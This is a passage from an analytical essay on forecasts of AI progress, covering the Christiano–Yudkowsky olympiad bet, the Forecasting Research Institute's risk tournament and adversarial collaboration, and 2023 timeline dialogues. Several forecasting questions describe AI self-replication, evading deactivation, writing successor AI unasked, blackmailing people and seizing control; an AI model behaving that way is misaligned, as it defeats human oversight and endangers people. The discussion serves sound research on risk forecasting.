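Someone who gave the two men's views even odds beforehand should therefore favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1 after a gold. Without one, they should favour Christiano's by about 52% to 48%. If Christiano had kept his earlier figure of under 4%, given before he looked at the problems, a gold would have favoured Yudkowsky's view by at least 4 to 1.

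Each man could expect to gain from the bet, although it looks lopsided. By Christiano's own figure, he would lose a full bit 8% of the time and gain 0.13 bits otherwise, for an average gain of about 0.04 bits. By Yudkowsky's figure, Yudkowsky would gain about 0.05 bits on average. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets like this one before either could expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano wrote that updates of this kind are "slow going" and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

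Some readers thought even one bit of evidence was too much. One commenter would have shifted the odds by a factor of 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if he lost, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. He moved the advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

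He also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (called fast takeoff in earlier sections) from 30% to 50%. This is the only time in his long argument with Yudkowsky that either man wrote down a probability of fast takeoff along with an event that would change it.

If Christiano gave a gold an 8% chance, and fast takeoff a 30% chance overall and 50% after a gold, then he must have thought a gold about 13% likely if takeoff was going to be fast (0.08 × 0.5 / 0.3) and about 6% likely if it wasn't (0.08 × 0.5 / 0.7). Without a gold, his 30% should have fallen to about 28%. His estimate of fast takeoff would therefore differ by 22 percentage points depending on the result, which made the olympiad a moderately strong crux for him. Yudkowsky gave no corresponding numbers.

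Christiano's reason was that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether trends continue, because theorem proving hardly had a trend. He also thought it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether investors pour money into valuable areas before AI transforms the economy, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value. His case for slow takeoff rested mainly on these claims, so raising his probability of fast takeoff by 20 points seems a lot for an event that would barely affect them.

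### July 2025

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its model had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, without tools or internet access.

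The olympiad's own graders marked only Google's answers. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its proofs, and they had to agree on every score, according to the announcement by its researcher Alexander Wei that opens the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Willison's understanding in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) was that Google took part officially and OpenAI did not. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the organisers had invited the company to a version in Lean, a formal proof language, and that it had declined.

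Christiano's terms allowed companies to grade themselves, so OpenAI's result might have been enough, but official graders marked Google's, which removed most of the doubt. Partial credit didn't matter because the models' five solutions were complete. Both companies announced their results within a week of the contest, the period in which Christiano had promised to assume that nobody had adjusted a system after a failed attempt. The difference between the two men's wordings didn't matter either. The only rule the models clearly broke was the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement, which Christiano's terms left out.

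The 2024 result would have been harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, but people had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Christiano had said in advance that a silver would not change his mind, and he had put the chance of "bronze or silver" at perhaps 20%.

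He was right about the hardest problem, problem 6, which neither company's model solved. Only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on it, and only 55 others got partial marks.

Christiano accepted the result on gold. A later comment under his post says that the Manifold market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would "figure out how that settled from our own viewpoints", and hoped they would write it up. Neither seems to have published such an account, so it is unclear whether Christiano's probability of fast takeoff rose to 50%, or whether other developments since 2022 had already moved it.

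### Epoch AI's argument that the problems taught little

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in its newsletter article *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* that the medals gave very little information about how AI's mathematical ability was advancing. The article attributed this to bad luck with the problems, whose difficulty was unusually uneven according to ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team.

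| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight is enough for a human, but the models needed a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases to check |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
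| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction, and the models didn't find the right answer |

An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but in 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or below for difficulty. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems in that period were as hard as problem 6. The 2025 results therefore placed the models' ability only within the wide range between "medium" and "brutal".

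AI systems were already near the bottom of that range. In May, Google had reported that a version of Gemini solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, solved problem 3 with four tries and came close on two others. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, harder than any of the five that the new models solved. Epoch AI did see one real advance in reliability. The new models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that computers can't check automatically.

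This argument doesn't show that the bet was uninformative, because the argument and the bet concern different periods. Epoch AI asked what someone who already knew what AI could do in early July 2025 would learn from the contest. The bet was about what would surprise someone forecasting in 2021. On 12 July, Manifold's traders put the chance of a gold by the end of the year at about 45%. If we take that as an informed observer's estimate, going from Christiano's 8% to 45% required about 2.5 bits of evidence, and the contest supplied only another 1.15. Most of the surprise had come earlier, from systems such as AlphaProof and from language models that learned to reason at length.

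But 45% is far from certainty. One reader of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and should not have changed the views of anyone who was paying attention. Another replied by pointing to the Manifold price, which had been around 85% earlier in the year and fell as July approached without an announcement.

### Whether Yudkowsky was vindicated

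When OpenAI announced its result, a commenter under Christiano's post called it "pretty close to 'EY wins'". There is a good case for this. In 2021 Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name any topic and beat him on it, and Yudkowsky did so with the Olympiad. Christiano had also conceded in advance that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's general claim that the future is hard to predict, and a sign that Christiano's own error bars were too narrow. In 2025, shortly before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

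He had been wrong about the method, too. He had worried mainly that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a lucky year by solving geometry, inequalities and other problems that suit machines. He thought solving those would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. The year did turn out to be lucky, with one very hard combinatorics problem that no model solved, but the winners were language models writing ordinary proofs.

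But the gold surprised Yudkowsky too, though less, since he had given it only a 16% chance. A commenter who posted an estimate of 30% in 2022, and could defend it only as an intuition, beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion. A gold was evidence against Christiano's forecast but only weak evidence for anything distinctive in Yudkowsky's.

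The gold is stronger evidence about the pace of AI progress than about takeoff. It came earlier than both men thought likely, which is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. But a fast takeoff requires abrupt change, and progress in the year before the gold doesn't look abrupt. AI systems went from solving four problems to solving five, and publicly available models were not far behind. Wei placed the result in a series based on how long the best humans take to solve each kind of problem, which rises from about 0.1 minutes for an older set of school problems to 1 minute, 10 minutes and now 100 minutes. Someone who believes in smooth progress can accept all of this and conclude that progress is faster than they thought. So I think Christiano's planned move to 50% on fast takeoff was too large for the gold that actually happened, though it might have been right for a sudden gold in 2022.

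People also disagree about how much further a system must go from solving olympiad problems to doing research, so they would draw quite different conclusions from a gold medal. In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a discussion from 2023, a commenter who appears to be Christiano wrote that the olympiad was easier than scientific work but "not very far away" from it. He would be surprised if a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, along with suitable training data, could not close the gap. Others replied that mathematics is unusually easy for machines to learn because software can verify proofs, and that skills that seem to need general intelligence in people have often turned out to be separable in AI.

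### What one bet can settle

A bet on an event with a set date can show whose forecast of that event was better, and by how much. The difference here was one bit, or a factor of two in the odds. Somebody who had favoured Christiano's overall view by 10 to 1 would now favour it by at most 5 to 1, which is still a probability of 83%. If they accept Christiano's reasons for discounting the result, their odds should shift by less.

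The bet's result is evidence about takeoff only given a stated connection between the two, and only Christiano stated one. Yudkowsky had reasons not to. In a log from the 2021 talks, Christiano and colleagues record him arguing that general AI will be like the Wright brothers' first flight, which happened one day and which nobody could have predicted from the history of travel. On that view, progress at school mathematics reveals little about how general AI will arrive, and an AI winning gold should hardly have changed his mind about takeoff. If so, their disagreement would have narrowed only because Christiano changed his view.

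In the comments on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the olympiad only after he had named several predictions that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. These included a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end of the world and a $10 trillion training run, which concern takeoff much more directly. Christiano responded by offering a bet, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10%, driven by automation, before 2045. Growth at 10% would raise output by 46% in four years, well short of his 2018 test but far above the 5% a year that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky would win once there was no longer time for four such years before the world ended, for instance if growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in one year. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying", since Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just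 before the world ended.

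## The tournament and the adversarial collaboration of 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller adversarial collaboration in 2023. In both, it collected credences from before and after, which are missing for the 2021 conversations, and tracked whether opponents moved toward each other.

Both projects focused on existential risk from AI by 2100 rather than on takeoff. These are separate questions, since someone can expect a fast takeoff that goes well or a slow one that ends in disaster. But several questions in the 2023 project were directly about takeoff. Participants forecast whether the computing power that AI needs would fall a hundredfold within a month, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year, and when AI would replace humans as the main force in events.

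### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI invited specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The specialists included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Over several stages, participants forecast threats such as nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, and explained their forecasts to one another, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

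Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not change either group's views much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

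Some readers thought the tournament had not tested the arguments fairly. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he was unprepared to explain his views to intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

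The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. An AI did so in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 showed that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. That is a secondary source, and some of its other figures conflict with FRI's, so the 9.7% is less certain than the olympiad dates.

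The olympiad result favours the experts' view of how fast AI improves. It is weaker evidence about whose extinction estimate is better, because someone can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about its consequences. It should still matter somewhat more to the superforecasters, since some sceptics in the follow-up project cited slow AI development as a reason for their low estimates.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

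FRI designed the 2023 project partly to answer the tournament's critics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them, and FRI expected everyone in the group to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%.

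An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. From 1 April to 31 May, participants wrote forecasts, argued on a private forum and held calls every two weeks in pairs, with one person from each side. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned combative. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

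| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 points to 19.9. Nearly all of this convergence came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

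Few of these changes seem to have come from argument. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, citing the shift in public opinion among other things. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the discussions. A fifth had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group that simply followed the news for two months, so we can't tell how much of the five-point drop would have happened anyway.

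The remaining 20-point gap is also larger than it sounds. Moving the median sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is 7.7 bits, down from 8.4 at the start, whereas the olympiad bet had a single bit at stake.

Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also give mixed accounts. In the survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

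### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other's arguments. The hours participants spent are some evidence against this, as are the summaries they wrote at the end, when FRI asked them for the three best arguments on each side.

The sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would take many separate failures, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed almost exactly these arguments to them. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically difficult, progress was fast, and commercial incentives made developers careless. They also knew of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs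 with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

The sceptics' version of the concerned case did miss one argument, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. The concerned group had put this first on its own list, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed its absence. The omission is significant because the argument mirrors the sceptics' own leading argument and reverses the starting point from which a forecaster should reason.

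FRI's staff judged the summaries and did not ask participants whether the other side had described their views fairly. Some participants complained of being misunderstood. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. The evidence supports Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Christiano did worse at restating each other's views after two months.

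### Two measures of a crux

The second explanation was that the sides expected different things by 2030. To test it, participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts and four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. For each crux C, participants estimated the probability of C and the probability of U, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, if C happened. FRI then calculated the probability of U if C did not happen, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of C happening or not, must average out to the present forecast of U.

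Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each crux in two ways. Both use a standard measure of the distance between two forecasts p and q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Roughly, it is how much worse you expect q to score than p if you believe p:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 10, the following formulas reproduce the worked examples that FRI published. The **value of information** is how far one person expects to move on learning whether C happened:

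VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and C a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if C happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information from C is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045. The maximum is 0.217, the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. C is therefore worth only about 2% of the maximum, even though its two outcomes would leave her estimates 12 points apart. It would still have ranked among the better questions for the concerned group.

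The **value of discrimination** is how far two people's disagreement should shrink. Let J be their disagreement, the sum of the divergences in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = J now − [c × J if C happens + (1 − c) × J if C doesn't happen]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. FRI calls the question a convergent crux if the result is positive, meaning the two should end up closer together, and a divergent crux if it is negative, meaning they should end up further apart.

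### The strongest crux

Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI asked this as both a flash question and a longer one. Counting both versions, it was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question came first for seven pairs.

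FRI illustrated it with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Catastrophe, if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, so the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466. This is about 5% below 0.493, hence the project's best-known result that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap.

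Rosenberg and colleagues also express this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have applied the 5.35% reduction in J to the gap in points, which is a different quantity. Averaging the two gaps in the table gives about 21.7, a fall of one point, so the abstract's "approximately 1 percentage point" is right.

The compromise probability hides a more important disagreement about how far the two forecasts will converge. On her own figures, Yael expects no convergence, because her forecast will on average stay the same and Blake's will hardly move. Blake, the sceptic, expects the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points, because he thinks the crux is unlikely to occur and that Yael would lower her forecast if it didn't. The one-point figure lies between these two expectations.

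Almost all the convergence should come if METR does not report the dangerous abilities. It could report them at any time, but their absence can't be confirmed until the end of 2030, when most of the other cruxes also resolve. So even the best crux would bring about most of its convergence seven years after the conversation that produced it.

### Other cruxes, and the opinions of friends

The table gives each group's median answers to several questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's beliefs. The last column is the median share of a pair's disagreement that the answer should remove. A negative number means the answer should increase the disagreement.

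| What happens (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned: chance | Sceptics: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous autonomy | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.35% |
| Computing needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
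| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 1.58% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 0.57% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.33% |

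The hundredfold fall in computing comes closest to an early sign of fast takeoff. Both groups saw it as evidence that an AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself, and nearly everyone agreed that it would be bad news.

The 22 participants disagreed about whether a year of 15% growth would raise the risk of catastrophe. That rate is near the 19% a year that Christiano's test for slow takeoff requires, though his test needs four such years. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lower risk. One of them, Xander, reasoned that if humanity had survived a year like that, it had probably built superhuman AI without being killed by it. Others took rapid growth as a sign that dangerous AI was close. People who argue about takeoff often focus on forecasting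 explosive growth, but even members of the concerned group disagreed about what it would mean for risk.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe at all on learning that the US economy had averaged 4% annual growth from 2023 to 2030. The same was true of a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release, even though its likelihood was one of the widest disagreements in the set, with the concerned group giving it an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%.

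Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about superforecasters supplied 1.15% of the maximum value of information for the sceptics, and the question about five alignment researchers supplied 2.43% for the concerned group. The researchers were Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, the first three of whom had taken part in the 2021 conversations. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would have ignored a change of mind among these researchers. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, remarked that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

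Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating a change of opinion as a sign that a new fact had emerged. Under Aumann's theorem, people should treat one another's opinions this way. Both groups did so with opinions from their own side, but much less with opinions from the other. The concerned participants gave some weight to the superforecasters (0.43% of the maximum), while the median sceptic gave none to the alignment researchers.

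All these figures depend on people's ability to predict their own reactions, which may be poor. The concerned group considered whether AIs would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes on the question, but 17% after an hour, which was below where they had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned participants also expected the policy questions to change their views very little, yet three of them cited policy as their reason for lowering their forecasts during the project. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the forecasts and code as *adversarial-collab*, so others can recompute the results.

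### Whether a much better crux could exist

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for stronger cruxes and invited readers to propose some. But it also suggested that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less."

The answer to a single question can remove almost all of a disagreement about AI risk, as an example in the project's documentation shows. Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused transformative growth by 2030 and lower it to under 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their beliefs are coherent, and learning whether the growth occurred would remove over 99% of their disagreement, as FRI measures it.

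Suppose two people give the crux the same probability p. Let g₁ be the difference between their forecasts if it happens and g₀ the difference if it doesn't. Their difference now is p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀. The expected size of the gap afterwards is p|g₁| + (1 − p)|g₀|, which can't be smaller than the size of the current gap. So people can expect a crux to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, and Sabien's definition of a double crux requires this disagreement. The same holds for J.

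FRI's remark therefore implies that people who have talked for long enough will have settled their differences over the crux. This is plausible when they disagree because one of them has evidence the other lacks, but much less plausible when the crux is a future event. Alice and Bob could share everything they know about economic growth and still be at 1% and 44%, because nobody can yet show them what will happen.

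Some real pairs had fairly strong cruxes after weeks of contact. The METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%. For another pair, Ash and Pascal, the question about AI-writing software would remove 22%. The median pair had much weaker cruxes, and the long wait until 2100 is a likely reason. To close the gap, an event before 2030 would have to bring the concerned group close to zero or the sceptics to about 20%. Even an in-principle solution to the alignment problem, endorsed by experts the concerned group chose, would have brought that group only to 2%, and they gave such a solution a 5% chance. The sceptics had even less room to expect a large change, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of later being above 1%.

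### When AI would take over events

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the long run. Most of it comes from a survey that one of the participants suggested.

Both sides expected powerful AI this century, meaning AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

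This is the closest the project came to a disagreement about takeoff, and the gap is very wide. The typical sceptic put some 350 years or more between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. Christiano expected takeoff to take years, and even Bostrom's slow takeoff could take only decades. But the question is about power, not ability, so a sceptic could expect AI far beyond human level much earlier and still think that people would keep control of it.

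The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Important tasks might still need humans after AI could do 95% of the others, as with self-driving cars. AI's physical skills, which it would need to control resources, might lag far behind its thinking. AI might run short of useful training data. Societies might also decide not to deploy it, which the median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant 4%. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could act through computers or by paying or blackmailing people.

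Stella, a concerned participant, made a version of the gradualist argument on the sceptics' behalf. If progress is smooth, no AI will be far ahead of all the others, and a large community of AIs may have good reason to preserve existing institutions. Hanson had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 2008.

FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being:

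| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues stress that the two groups' totals are similar, about 40% and 30% over a thousand years. Several sceptics said they considered even a small risk far too high. But the totals are similar partly because the question was broad, covering misuse by people as well as outcomes that AI causes itself. The groups still disagreed widely on whether an AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, at 12% against 0.02%. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

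Nobody has a measured track record of forecasting centuries ahead. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill concerns geopolitical events within two years, and many participants said their long-run figures were very rough.

### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. They agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

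Teshi, a concerned participant, described two habits in estimating the risk of extinction. "Default success" means listing what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying the probabilities. "Default failure" means listing what must go right for humanity to survive and multiplying those instead. With five independent conditions at 50% each, the first gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%, so the answer depends almost entirely on which list someone thinks is the right one to write.

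Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics preferred precedents. Commenters on the institute's summary disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants also reason this way about subjects other than AI. Another thought the pattern followed from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to precedents. A third agreed, but wrote that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

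His argument would be stronger if those forecasters had a track record on AI. Their olympiad forecast missed by ten years, which counts against them, but it is only one question. FRI expects to know much more in 2030 about which group made better short-run forecasts, but it leaves open how much that should affect trust in the groups' forecasts for 2100.

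## Published dialogues from 2023 to 2026

While FRI's participants used aliases, better-known people kept debating AI progress under their own names. The exchanges they published from 2023 onwards were shorter and tidier than the 2021 logs, and one ended in a text that both sides signed.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil to a three-hour written conversation and published it as *AI Timelines* on 10 November 2023. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. Habryka first asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

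*AI Timelines* is about when advanced AI will arrive, but the participants' answers depended on how much AI could speed up AI research, which is a question about takeoff. Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster if it had an AI that did the work of a remote engineer. Habryka objected that recent progress seemed to come mostly from more computing power, which extra engineers can't supply. Kokotajlo replied that roughly half of it had come from better algorithms, so research could accelerate rapidly even if chip production did not. In the comments, he predicted that AI would become able to do remote jobs, then to overpower humanity, then to do every job, probably all in the same year and possibly in the same month.

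Cotra expected the tenfold speed-up too, and later a hundredfold one, but only after laboratories had spent some time learning to use the first engineer-like systems. She had repeatedly overestimated how fast impressive demonstrations would become useful products. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021.

They also disagreed about whether AI would be able to replace the remote jobs while training runs could still grow quickly. Developers could enlarge the runs by spending more money, but within a few years they would have to wait for new chip factories and data centres. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace the jobs before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A modest disagreement about how much computing power AI needs therefore becomes a large one about dates, because computing power would grow much more slowly after that point.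 Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% was "literally one bit of evidence", and that it is hard to argue about whether somebody really has one bit. The difference is actually about 1.6 bits, since the odds move from 1:3 to 1:1, but this doesn't affect her point.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model based on computing power had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure it had, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to this kind of AI and estimated that it would take much longer.

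The clearest crux was transfer, the ability to learn something quite unlike anything in the training data. Erdil said he would shorten his timelines substantially if an AI trained on some kinds of video game became decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play. By Habryka's summary, Erdil's timelines would then be more like Cotra's, and Cotra's would be like Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's wouldn't change, since he didn't think AI needed this ability. The spread of medians would shrink from 4–40 years to something like 4–13. But Cotra leaned slightly against such transfer appearing within the next decade, and if it didn't appear, all three would stay roughly where they had started.

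### Six stages to AGI

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario in six stages, from early 2024 to late 2026, and asked everyone what their credence in artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 would be as each stage came true. He later stressed that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran a year ahead of his median forecast.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
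| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Developers turn it into a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly double their output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
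| 5. AI does basically all the AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between the start and stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rise ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold, so the three would update by similar amounts on two years of dramatic news. They would still disagree because they started so far apart, and the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil would grow from 44 to 60 percentage points.

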